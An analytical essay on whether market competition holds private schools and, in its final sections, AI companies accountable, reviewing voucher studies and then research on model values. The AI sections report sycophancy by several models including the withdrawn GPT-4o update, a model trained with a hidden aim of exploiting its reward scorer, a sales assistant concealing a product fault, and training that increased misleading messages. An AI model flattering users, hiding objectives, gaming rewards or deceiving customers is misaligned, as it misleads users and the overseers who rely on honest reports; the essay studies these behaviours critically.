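American states differ on what private schools must publish in return for public money. Under the laws in force at the start of 2026, Indiana required voucher schools to give the state's own tests, so parents could compare their results with those of public schools. Florida, Texas and North Carolina required private schools to test publicly funded pupils, but let them use different tests from public schools. Arizona didn't require tests for children with education savings accounts. The new federal scholarships have no academic requirements either.

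Some supporters of choice think parents provide all the accountability a private school needs. A parent sees the child every day and can switch schools at once, while a state may take years to act on bad results. Supporters also worry that a required test will dictate the curriculum, since a school that teaches fractions a year later than the state does will look bad even if its pupils catch up. Good schools might refuse vouchers to avoid the test, leaving parents with fewer options.

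Others who favour choice, such as the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, want schools that take public money to test pupils and publish the results. Evidence from Pakistan can support their case. The villages studied there already had choice, competition and almost no regulation, yet scores rose and fees fell when outsiders tested every school and published the results. Nobody ordered a school to close or told one what to teach. Publishing results can therefore give parents' choices more influence over schools without putting officials in charge.

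This argument requires results that parents can compare across schools. A private report on one child's score doesn't help a parent choose between two schools, and neither do school averages if the schools used different tests. Andrabi and colleagues contrast their report cards with an earlier experiment in India that had no effect on learning. Parents in that experiment learned how children in their village were doing, but not how each school was doing.

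Even a common test would be less informative about many voucher schools than about public ones. If a private school has 12 voucher pupils spread over six grades and tests only them, its average score will depend heavily on luck and leave out most of its pupils. Some of the 12 may have come from home schooling with no earlier scores, so nobody can calculate their value added. The state could also test the pupils whose parents pay the full fee, but private schools are likely to resist that most of all.

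## Whether losing pupils makes schools improve

If every voucher school published comparable results, researchers could see how well its pupils did, but not whether competition had made any school better. People who argue about vouchers often run three claims together:

- Pupils who use vouchers learn more than they would have in public school.
- Public schools that could lose pupils to vouchers teach better as a result.
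- Bad schools shrink or close, and better ones take their pupils.

Each claim can be true when the others are false. If 30 children leave Elm Street for Hillcrest, which teaches mathematics better, they may learn more while Elm Street stays the same. Or the threat of losing them may lead Elm Street to hire better teachers. The children who stay then learn more too, and those who leave may do no better than them. In that case, a study comparing the two groups would find that vouchers made no difference, even though competition had improved Elm Street.

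Market accountability requires that losing pupils either makes a school teach better or leads to its replacement by a better one. It doesn't strictly require voucher users to learn more. An elected board could move the same 30 children to Hillcrest, and they would benefit without any school having to answer to parents. But voucher users' results help to show whether the money goes to schools that teach well. If pupils learn less at a voucher school and it stays full, it has little financial reason to improve.

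### Public schools in Florida

Florida launched a tax-credit scholarship for low-income children in 2002. The number of scholarships grew from 15,585 in the first year to 108,098 in 2017–18. *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students* (Figlio, Hart and Karbownik, 2023) followed about 1.2 million public school pupils over most of this period.

In 2000, before the state announced the programme, some public schools had many private schools nearby and others had few. If the risk of losing pupils makes schools improve, the growth in scholarships should have helped pupils most at public schools with many private schools nearby. The researchers used data from 2000 because private schools might later have opened wherever the public schools were worst. They also compared each pupil's results across years, so a school couldn't appear to improve just because its weakest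 pupils had left.

By 2013–14, reading and mathematics scores had risen by about 0.14 standard deviations more in schools with above-average competition than in the others. Suspensions and absences had also fallen more. Earlier American studies, which mostly covered the first few years of a programme, also tended to find small gains for public school pupils.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the growth in scholarships. Figlio and colleagues write that doubling the programme would raise scores by 0.051 standard deviations more in the competitive areas. But their calculation uses the logarithm of the number of scholarships, so their estimate implies about 0.035. On the same basis, the programme's growth to 2013–14 would explain only about half of the 0.14 gain. Schools may also have taken the threat more seriously once they saw that the programme would last, or their scores may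 have been rising for some other reason.

That second possibility is the main threat to the study. Schools with many private schools nearby were more often in cities and had poorer pupils. When Florida created the scholarships, Congress was debating the No Child Left Behind Act, which put pressure on low-scoring schools and could have helped the same schools that faced the most competition. The researchers found no sign that these schools were already catching up before the programme, but they had only three years of earlier data. When they allowed for different trends in each region of Florida, the estimated effect fell by about 30%.

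Scores also rose somewhat among better-off pupils, whom schools weren't at risk of losing to the programme because their families earned too much to get a scholarship. This is the most encouraging result for supporters of vouchers, because it is what we would expect if schools that compete for some families improve for everyone.

However, schools facing more competition became more likely to get an A from the state and more likely to get a D or an F. Doubling the programme raised the chance of each outcome by roughly 1.5 percentage points. The state's grades depend on which pupils remain, so the extra low grades don't prove that teaching got worse. But they suggest that some schools may lose pupils and not recover even when schools improve on average, as Hirschman feared.

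### Chile's nationwide vouchers

Chile's experience is much less encouraging. From 1981 the government paid tuition-free private schools the same amount per pupil as public schools. More than 1,000 private schools opened, and the private share of enrolment rose from 20% to 40% by 1988. *When Schools Compete, How Do They Compete?* (Hsieh and Urquiola, 2003) compared municipalities where private schooling grew quickly with those where it grew slowly.

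They looked at the average results of all pupils in a municipality, because the results of public schools alone can be misleading. Suppose all the pupils in a municipality attend one public school, where 40 strong pupils score 70 and 60 weaker ones score 50, for an average of 58. The strong pupils leave for a private school, and the public school responds by teaching better, so the remaining pupils now score 53. The public school's average has fallen by 5 points, although every child still there has gained 3. If the strong pupils still score 70, the average for the whole municipality has risen from 58 to 59.8.

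The table shows how results changed for each 10-percentage-point rise in a municipality's private enrolment, compared with municipalities where it didn't rise.

| | 1982–88 | 1982–96 |
|---|---|---|
| **Language score** | −0.6 points | −1.4 points |
| **Mathematics score** | −0.7 points | −1.6 points |
| **Share of pupils repeating grades** | +1.0 percentage point | No data |
| **Years of schooling completed by ages 10–15** | −0.08 | −0.22 |

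For comparison, municipalities' average scores in 1982 had a standard deviation of a little over 6 points. In the shorter period, only the rise in repetition was statistically significant. In the longer one, only the fall in years of schooling remained significant once Hsieh and Urquiola allowed for other trends. The figures are therefore weak evidence that vouchers did harm, but they do not show the large improvement that some economists had expected.

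The main doubt is whether schools were already getting worse where private schools grew fastest. If they were, the comparison could miss a benefit from vouchers. Hsieh and Urquiola allowed for several earlier trends and got similar results. They also predicted private growth from each municipality's size, urbanisation and inequality in 1982, and most of the estimates became more negative. But cities may have differed from the countryside in other ways, so the doubt remains. A cruder check avoids comparing municipalities. Between 1970 and 1999, Chile's typical pupil made no progress in international science and mathematics tests relative to pupils in 12 other countries.

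Public schools lost many pupils but may have had little reason to respond, because hardly any closed and municipal budgets could protect a school from the loss of money. But this can't be the whole explanation. Private schools depended on enrolment, and if competition had made them much better than public schools, average results should have risen as pupils moved to them.

Hsieh and Urquiola think that private schools competed for better pupils instead. Most of them screened children with tests or parent interviews, and some new ones adopted uniforms and English names, which parents associated with elite schools. Recruiting a strong pupil helped one school but hurt another, and public schools' results fell furthest behind the local average where private enrolment grew most.

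A 2008 reform in Chile offered more money for disadvantaged pupils. Feigenberg, Yan and Rivkin concluded that it didn't effectively help the poorest children get a high-quality education, according to the Royal Economic Society's *Targeted School Voucher Program Ineffective*.

The results from Florida and Chile don't necessarily conflict. The Florida study measured whether public schools improved for the pupils who stayed, while the Chile study measured whether the average pupil across the whole market did better. The programmes also differed. Florida's scholarships went to a few percent of pupils, all from low-income families, and Figlio and colleagues say that private schools there generally couldn't select among applicants. In Chile, every child could use a voucher and schools could choose which children to admit.

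### Competition without vouchers in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles school district let families in some neighbourhoods, called Zones of Choice, choose among a few nearby public high schools. Elsewhere it kept assigning pupils by address. *The Impact of Public School Choice* (Campos and Kearns, 2023) compared how results changed in the two kinds of neighbourhood after the zones began.

According to Chicago Booth's *Does Restricting Choice Lead to Better Schools?*, the zones had started well behind the rest of the district in achievement and in enrolment at four-year colleges, but their gains closed both gaps. The effects were larger for schools that faced more competition.

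This method assumes that schools in the zones would otherwise have changed in the same way as schools in other neighbourhoods. The estimates would be too high if families or teachers in the zones were already changing in ways that helped schools, or if the district gave those schools other help at the same time. Gains were larger where competition was stronger, which makes these explanations less likely, but zones with more competition could have differed in other ways.

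Even if the estimates are right, they may not apply to most voucher programmes. The Cato Institute's *The Impact of Public School Choice* points out that parents had only a few schools to compare. Those schools also had similar pupils. Campos himself expects weaker effects in a city like New York.

The competing schools also all belonged to one district under an elected board. The study therefore supports the idea that competition can improve schools, but not that public money has to go to private ones. Someone who prefers democratic control could reasonably cite Los Angeles as a case where an elected board chose to use competition and succeeded.

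### What happened to voucher users

Louisiana's voucher programme for disadvantaged children produced some of the worst test results of any voucher programme. Lotteries decided which children got places, so *Free to Choose* (Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters, 2015) could compare lottery winners with similar children who had lost. Attending a voucher school lowered mathematics scores by 0.4 standard deviations, which would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 34th, and made a failing score 50% more likely. Scores in reading, science and social studies also fell.

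Earlier lottery studies of school choice had almost always found benefits or no effect. The 2017 version of *Free to Choose* suggests that this may be because parents can choose schools wisely, and calls Louisiana a counterexample. Parents in Louisiana had applied for the places, and because a lottery decided who got them, the results are hard to attribute to differences between the children who won and those who lost.

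Test scores may not show everything a school does for its pupils. Earlier research had found that Ohio's EdChoice vouchers, which are unconnected with the advocacy group EdChoice, lowered users' test scores. In 2025 the Urban Institute, a research organisation, published a study of the vouchers by Chingos, Figlio and Karbownik. According to The Truth Toledo, a local news outlet, it was the first study to follow users of such a programme through college graduation.

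The researchers compared more than 6,000 children who first used the vouchers between 2008 and 2014 with over 500,000 similar children in public schools. *Ohio's School Choice Success Story* (2025), a Wall Street Journal editorial, reports that voucher users were 15 percentage points more likely to attend college and 9 points more likely to graduate. According to EdChoice's *New Study Finds Improved Academic Outcomes Among Ohio Voucher Students*, only about 1,400 of the users were old enough for the researchers to follow to the expected end of college.

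The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Expanding student choices is one of the best things a state can do* reports a gain in college graduation of 10 percentage points for both black and white students, an increase of 136% for black students and 79% for white students. These figures imply that the graduation rate rose from about 7% to 17% for black students and from about 13% to 23% for white students.

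These differences are large, but the Ohio study had no lottery. The researchers matched children by background and earlier results, but a parent who applies for a voucher may also push harder for college than a parent with the same income who doesn't. Children who used the vouchers for at least four years did even better, which may be because of the schools or because the most committed families stayed that long.

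If the Ohio estimates are roughly right, parents had good reason to keep their children in schools that lowered the children's test scores. In a passage Jacobs quotes on her education blog, the researchers suggest that private schools may have incentives to focus on things other than state exams. A state that removed schools for poor scores might then have removed some that were helping their pupils.

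But some schools with falling scores may have no hidden benefits. The Dayton Daily News reports that a 2019 study found positive effects on college enrolment in Florida and Milwaukee, but a 2021 study found no statistically significant effect in Louisiana.

### Whether rules kept better schools out of Louisiana

Some supporters of choice blame Louisiana's results on its regulations. Schools that joined the programme had to admit voucher pupils without selecting them, accept the voucher as full payment and give those pupils the state's tests. Good private schools that could fill their places with fee-paying pupils may have stayed out, leaving the programme to weaker schools that needed the money.

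Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues found some support for part of this argument. Participating schools charged below-average tuition, and the losses in mathematics were concentrated among the cheaper ones. They suggest that low-quality schools may have been more likely to join. The pattern also counts against the explanation that private schools did badly only because they hadn't taught to the state's tests, since that should have affected expensive schools too.

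But weak schools might have joined even with fewer rules. Suppose a voucher is worth $5,500 and a school must accept it as full payment. A school that could fill its places with pupils paying $9,000 loses $3,500 on each voucher pupil it takes instead. A half-empty school that charges $4,500 gets $1,000 more from a voucher pupil than from a fee-paying one. Dropping the tests and letting schools select their pupils wouldn't change either amount. Letting schools charge extra might attract the $9,000 school, but many disadvantaged families couldn't pay the difference.

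Rules can drive schools away. When Milwaukee's programme capped enrolment, schools became more likely to leave it without failing, according to the Fordham Institute's *School failure in Milwaukee's school voucher program*. Some may have become charter schools. But a cap limits a school's income, so we can't infer from this how many schools would leave because of a test. The Louisiana results fit the complaint about regulation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the voucher paid too little to attract better schools.

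### School closures in Milwaukee

Milwaukee has had school vouchers since 1990. Using 25 years of data, Ford and Andersson (2019) found in *Determinants of Organizational Failure in the Milwaukee School Voucher Program* that 41% of participating private schools had failed. In a passage quoted by Ravitch (2016) in *Michael R. Ford*, Ford puts the number of schools that no longer existed at 102. Some closed after the state cut off their voucher money, and others simply shut.

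New schools were much more likely to fail. Of those that entrepreneurs started, 67.8% failed, and the Fordham Institute says start-ups accounted for 80% of all failures. By these figures, only about one in six of the other schools failed.

Ford and Andersson counted schools that ceased to exist, whatever their academic results. They tested a school's age, its affiliation with a larger institution, its market share and the rules it faced, none of which measures how well it taught. A supporter of markets could take the closures as evidence that the sanction works, since a public school with terrible results can stay open for decades, but the study doesn't show that the schools that closed taught badly.

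Enrolment and outside support could explain many closures without any difference in teaching. Suppose two schools each have 60 pupils with $10,000 vouchers, and each spends $550,000 of that $600,000 on staff and supplies. One also pays $100,000 in rent, while the other uses its church's building for free. The first loses $50,000 a year and closes, even if it teaches better, while the second has $50,000 left over. The Fordham Institute similarly notes that religious schools probably benefit from the support of an archdiocese or religious order.

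At least one closed school was also bad. When LifeSkills Academy shut, only one of its 66 pupils met state standards in either reading or mathematics, according to Education Next's *What Can We Learn from the Nation's Oldest Voucher Program?*. It had already lost a third of its pupils, so some parents may have noticed the problem, but the rest had stayed. Other schools closed because of fraud, unreliable enrolment or the ordinary difficulties of running a small business. These cases don't show whether a good school in Milwaukee was much more likely to survive than a bad one.

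*Unfettered Choice Has Not Delivered on Promises to Milwaukee Families* (Jochim, 2025) reports Ford's estimate that taxpayers sent $196.6 million to schools that soon closed. Jochim thinks the damage to children was harder to repair. Parents had to find new schools, often in the middle of the year, and many children went back to the public schools their parents had been determined to leave.

Closing a bad school can still be worth the disruption if its pupils move somewhere better, and the Fordham Institute reports positive results from closures in Ohio. Families have less chance to find a better school when theirs fails suddenly. PA Times' *Mitigating and Learning From School Failures in School Choice Programs* recommends checking a school's finances and requiring accreditation before it joins a school choice program. Such checks would probably prevent some failures, but *In Milwaukee school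 vouchers have helped many private schools to fail* (Ford, 2017) warns that barriers to entry can also keep out new ideas.

### Universal programmes in 2025 and 2026

Most of the American evidence comes from programmes for disadvantaged children, but the newest programmes are open to more families. The Ohio study covers children who started using vouchers by 2014, when the programme mainly served low-income pupils from weak public schools. Ohio has since opened the programme to every child, and it has more than doubled in size. The new pupils may not gain as much, because some come from families that have other ways to get them into good schools and college.

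Florida's results may not carry over to universal programmes either. In the years Figlio and colleagues studied, a child could get a first scholarship only after a full year in a Florida public school or on entering kindergarten or first grade. Most families already using private schools therefore couldn't claim one, and a new scholarship usually meant that a public school lost a pupil or failed to gain one.

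Texas now has about as many participants as Florida had in 2017–18, but fewer than 20,000 of the Texas participants had attended a public school the year before. Most of the others had no public school place to give up, so their awards did not move them from one school to another. The pattern is the same in several other states, but not in Arizona.

Awards to children already in private school can still put some pressure on public schools. They may keep a child from returning to public school when the parents run short of money, and they may help new private schools open. The threat that other families will leave could also put pressure on public schools before many do. But a family can't credibly threaten to leave without an award, and many Texas applicants were still on the waiting list.

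It is too early to know whether the Texas programme will improve public schools. If it does, the effect per dollar will probably be smaller than in Florida, because much of the money goes to families who had already left public schools or never enrolled in them. Texas could increase the pressure on public schools by limiting new awards to their pupils and children starting school, as Florida did. Parents who already pay for private school would then get nothing, which would be hard to reconcile with the promise of a programme for every child.

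## What users can tell about an AI model's values, and what they reward

Competition improves what customers notice, such as the uniforms at some of Chile's new private schools. AI companies likewise have reason to improve what their users can observe. A chatbot user can try a rival in a minute, which no parent can do with a school, but a few conversations reveal only some of a model's values.

### What a user can observe

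Users can recognize some of a model's values almost immediately. If they ask for help with a misleading advertisement, they see whether the model refuses, and they can tell whether its tone is friendly or preachy. Other values are credence qualities, which are hard to judge even after using the model, like a school's effect on a child's character.

| Model value | What a user would need in order to judge it |
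|---|---|
| **Tone, and refusals of the user's own requests** | An afternoon's use |
| **Political slant** | Many matched questions, judged fairly |
| **Flattery** | An honest second opinion on the same problem |
| **Honesty under pressure** | The answer the model would have given without the pressure |
| **Hidden loyalties** | Access to the model's training or internal workings |

Political slant is harder to detect than it seems. Suppose a user asks a model ten political questions and six of the answers lean left. A model with no slant would give at least six left-leaning answers 38% of the time by chance, so this result is weak evidence of slant. To have a good chance of detecting a model that leans left in 60% of its answers, the user would need to ask about 200 questions and judge every answer without being swayed by their own politics.

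Researchers can compare models on everyone's behalf and find out far more than any one user could. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. The respondents thought that most of the models leaned left. The study measured how slanted the answers seemed, which isn't quite the same as how slanted they were.

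Honesty under pressure is harder for users to judge. A shop might use a model as its sales assistant and instruct it not to discourage purchases. When a customer asks whether a laptop is reliable, the model might answer yes, even though it would have mentioned a battery fault without that instruction. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question with and without the instruction, but the customer sees only one answer, just as a parent sees how a child does at only one school.

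A model might also have been trained to secretly favour somebody's interests. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the scoring system used to train it. Four teams then looked for the aim without knowing what it was. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. We can't estimate from one artificial model and four teams how often hidden aims would escape notice. But an ordinary user is in a worse position than the fourth team, because that team knew there was something to find.

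### Documents, indices and leaderboards

By late 2026, users could consult several kinds of quality signal besides their own conversations, though each kind shares a fault with school ratings.

Some providers publish the values they want their models to have, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. These documents let outsiders object to a policy or point out when a model breaks it. But they describe what a company intends, which training doesn't always achieve. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released an update so flattering that the company had to withdraw it.

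Providers also publish system cards, which are reports on how a new model did in safety tests. A system card can cover things users would never see for themselves, such as whether the model deceived its testers. But the provider usually picks the tests, runs most of them and writes the report, and different providers run different tests. A user comparing two models is therefore in much the same position as a parent comparing two private schools that set their own exams.

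Outside organisations rate AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and elsewhere compile, scores companies on how much they disclose about matters such as training data and use. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, grades companies' safety practices, and in December 2025 it gave no company more than a C+. These ratings may influence journalists, investors and large customers. They are less informative about a model's values, since a company that trains its model to flatter people could still get full marks for transparency by disclosing this.

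Preference leaderboards come closest to measuring what users like. On the best-known one, which began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site ranks the models by these votes. A visitor who can't check the facts may vote for the answer that looks more thorough, and the site's operators found that length and formatting affected the votes enough to need a statistical correction.

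Companies can also improve their rank without improving the model they sell. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before it released Llama 4. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and luck typically moves a measured score by 10 points in either direction. The highest-scoring one will score about 20 points too high on average, so a company that publishes only that score will appear to have made progress when it hasn't. Meta also entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 that was chattier than the public release, which ranked much lower.

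### Rewarding flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon shared examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and encouraging bad decisions, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days after the release.

OpenAI said afterwards that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in the company's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off.

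Users therefore helped cause the problem by individually rewarding answers that pleased them, and helped end it by comparing answers in public, where they could see that the model was praising everybody. Similarly, parents in Los Angeles acted on figures about schools only when many of their neighbours had received the figures too. But the flattery was also extreme enough to be funny, and a milder version might have lasted much longer.

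Models from several companies have flattered users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all 2,000 writers were, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Reddit users may judge strangers more harshly than most people would, but the models also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly troubling actions, such as lying about when a document was sent.

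Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had judged the writer wrong, and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got flattering replies differed from the others.

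| | Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | Imagined conflict, with the reply's supposed author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| **Belief that they were in the right** | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | −28% | −21% | −10% |

It made no significant difference to these results whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether participants thought a human had written it.

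The participants also preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise. In a preprint with the same title that covers the first and third experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model on such ratings would make it more flattering, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

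Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings don't show what people would choose if they could compare. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering model, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the flattering model 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from random picking. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their model gave the most useful advice.

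Some users may mistake feeling understood for getting good advice, like the mother who takes strong classmates as a sign of good teaching, and better information could change their minds. Others may want comfort, which a flattering model provides, just as the other mother wants strong classmates for her son. In that case, part of the harm falls on somebody outside the conversation, such as the friend who never gets an apology, which Friedman would have called a neighbourhood effect.

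The experiment also gives some support to the market argument, because 45% of participants chose one of the other two models. A company could support itself by serving people who want to be challenged, provided they know which company to go to.

A later study suggests that extra flattery may not win much approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants used either an ordinary model, a deliberately objective one, or one of two flattering ones. They rated the objective model lower than the ordinary one on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26), but the ordinary model's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the flattering models. If this is typical, a company has little to gain by making its model more flattering than usual, and may lose users' approval by making it more objective. Ordinary models may already have been flattering enough,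 as Cheng and colleagues' tests suggest.

Some users notice when a model is sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, reports complaints that ChatGPT's praise had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Only about 1.3% of the discussions raised this problem of trust, and other users valued the validation as a kind of therapy. We can't infer from online discussions how common either view is, but a company that reads them will get conflicting feedback.

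### How rival biases can cancel out

So far this looks bad for market accountability, but competition between providers might still serve users well even if every provider has the wrong values. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen under certain conditions, and gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies.

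Suppose the doctor will prescribe either drug A or drug B. The sponsor of Model 1 makes drug A, and the sponsor of Model 2 makes drug B. Both sponsors care about the patient, but each also values a prescription of its own drug at an extra b points. For a particular patient, drug A is worth 60 points, drug B is worth 70, and b is 20.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to the patient** | 60 | 70 |
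| **Value to Model 1's sponsor** | 80 | 70 |
| **Value to Model 2's sponsor** | 60 | 90 |
| **Average of the two sponsors** | 70 | 80 |

Model 1's sponsor prefers the worse drug, but the sponsors' average puts drug B ahead by 10 points, the same margin as the patient's interests do. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, one sponsor gets the bonus and the other doesn't, so the average bonus is always b/2, or 10 points. The two biases cancel out because adding the same amount to both drugs leaves the gap between them unchanged.

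Collina and colleagues call the general condition approximate market alignment. Let u be the user's utility, meaning a score from 0 to 1 for how well things turn out for her, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the same outcomes scored by each of k providers. The condition holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

is never more than a small error ε away from u, whatever the user does and whatever the facts turn out to be. In the drug example both weights are a half, c is −b/2 and ε is zero. None of the providers has to share the user's values, as long as they are wrong in sufficiently different ways.

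This average matters even if nobody knows it, because it guarantees that some provider will gain by offering a better model. Suppose half the doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 70 points and the wrong one 60. The models can distinguish these two groups, but the doctor can't. At first she uses Model 1, which recommends drug A for everyone.

| Average value per patient | Drug A for everyone | The right drug for each patient |
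|---|---|---|
| **To the patients** | 65 | 70 |
| **To Model 1's sponsor** | 85 | 80 |
| **To Model 2's sponsor** | 65 | 80 |

Model 2's sponsor can gain 15 points by making its model honest, because the doctor will then switch to it. Model 1's sponsor preferred the old arrangement, but it can't get her back by offering worse advice.

The proof for any number of providers works the same way. If the user could do better, the weighted average of the providers' utilities could rise too, so at least one provider would gain by offering the better model. In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its own model, so the user's utility must already be within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her.

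These providers care only about what the doctor prescribes. Model 1's sponsor doesn't mind if she stops using it, as long as she keeps prescribing the sponsor's drug to half her patients. This may describe a drug company or a government quite well, but most AI companies also want subscriptions.

### Biases that every provider shares

The errors don't cancel if the providers are wrong in the same way. Suppose both providers own shares in the maker of drug A, so both add the 20-point bonus to it. For the patient who does better on drug B, each provider values drug A at 80 and drug B at 70. Because their values are identical, any weighted average of them is also 80 for drug A and 70 for drug B.

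The best available constant is −10, which leaves an error of 10 points on either drug, so ε is b/2. The theorem's limit on the patients' loss is then 20 points. But they would lose only 10 if the doctor gave every patient the wrong drug, so the guarantee rules nothing out here. Competition doesn't help either, because neither sponsor has a reason to offer honest advice. Each gets 85 points per patient if the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone, and 80 if she prescribes the right drug.

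A bias shared by all the models poses the same problem as the bad textbook that all three schools used. Flattery may be such a bias, since every company that depends on subscriptions or ratings benefits when users like its model. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that all of them flattered people to some degree, which is consistent with a shared bias.

Collina and colleagues suggest another way the condition could hold. If every provider tries to match the user's values and errs at random, the errors will tend to average out. Their formula shows that for a decision with 10 options and 10 possible states of the world, 415 independently trained models would be enough for a 95% chance of bringing ε down to 0.1. That is far more than the number of leading AI companies, although fewer might be enough with the right weights. The errors also have to be independent, and companies that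 train on much of the same text and hire people to rate answers in similar ways will probably make some of the same errors.

Their experiments give the condition some support. In one, a language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios in the role of an ordinary person, then scored them again under 100 reworded versions of the instructions. The best weighted combination of the reworded versions had about half the squared error of the best single version. Another experiment compared people's answers to opinion surveys with those of nine language models, and a weighted combination of the models again came closer than any single model. A simple average sometimes did worse than the best single model, so the choice of weights matters.

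The first of these experiments used 100 versions of one company's model, not models from rival companies. More importantly, both experiments test whether a suitable combination exists, not whether real companies would behave as the theory predicts. Collina and colleagues did simulate the competition, with up to six invented providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases she did much better with two providers than with one.

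### A doctor who can't compare the models

The version of the theory in which the doctor picks a single model makes a big assumption, that she first evaluates each model and works out how well her patients would do with it. Model 2's sponsor made its model honest only because the doctor would notice and switch.

Suppose the doctor can't measure her patients' results and chooses the model that sounds more confident. Model 1 confidently recommends drug A for everyone. If Model 2 becomes honest, it will admit that some cases are uncertain, and the doctor will stay with Model 1. Model 2's sponsor still gets 65 points instead of 80, so it gains nothing from the model's honesty. The biases still cancel out in theory, but the patients keep getting the wrong drug half the time.

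In another version, the doctor consults all the models before each decision, as a careful user might put the same question to three chatbots. She no longer has to choose the best model, because if any of them reveals which drug is right, she can act on it. But she still has to recognise which of the conflicting answers to believe, and the theory assumes she draws the correct conclusions from everything she hears. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and call for methods that demand less of users.

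The theory therefore helps most with values that users can judge. If one company's model refuses too many harmless requests and another's refuses too few, users will notice both faults, and a company in between can win them over. The theory helps least with hidden loyalties, even though the drug example is about one. A hospital could detect a hidden loyalty better than a single doctor could, by running each model on thousands of old cases and comparing the recommendations with what happened to the patients.

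### Many users with different values

A real provider serves millions of people who disagree about what a good model would do. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to many users and find that the results depend heavily on whether providers can treat users differently.

In the personalised version, a provider can offer each user a different model, as a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations does to some extent. Competition then works as if each user were a separate market, so the original condition has to hold separately for each one. If it does, every user gets nearly as much as she would from an aligned model limited to the information that all the providers have.

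In the anonymous version, each provider offers everyone the same model. The same condition no longer guarantees anything, and Collina and colleagues construct a case in which users learn nothing useful from the models. A provider that dislikes what some users would do with a piece of information can withhold it from them only by withholding it from everybody. With some further assumptions, the guarantee returns under a stricter condition, that providers' aims are close to a weighted combination of their users' aims. In a test on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, errors were about 40% larger for the stricter condition than for the original one.

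This is a real argument for personalisation, but in practice personalisation would make an old problem worse by removing the protection that careless users get from careful ones. At Elm Street, 40 informed families could protect the other 360 only if the principal had no way to serve them separately. A personalised model can serve each user separately, so it could give unbiased advice to a doctor who checks her patients' results and favour the sponsor's drug with one who doesn't. This can't happen in the theory, which assumes that every user evaluates her own model perfectly. Personalisation would also make outside testing less informative, because testers would see only how the model behaves with them.

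### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came to a much gloomier conclusion about competition. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that people would choose over competing ones. The messages were sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

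Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different biographies, who read two messages, commented on them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the messages that most of the audience had picked. In a second method, which usually won more of the audience, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. They used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check the new messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the second method.

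| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales** | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections** | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections** | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media** | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media** | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

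Misleading content increased in five of the six rows, although El and Zou told the models to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

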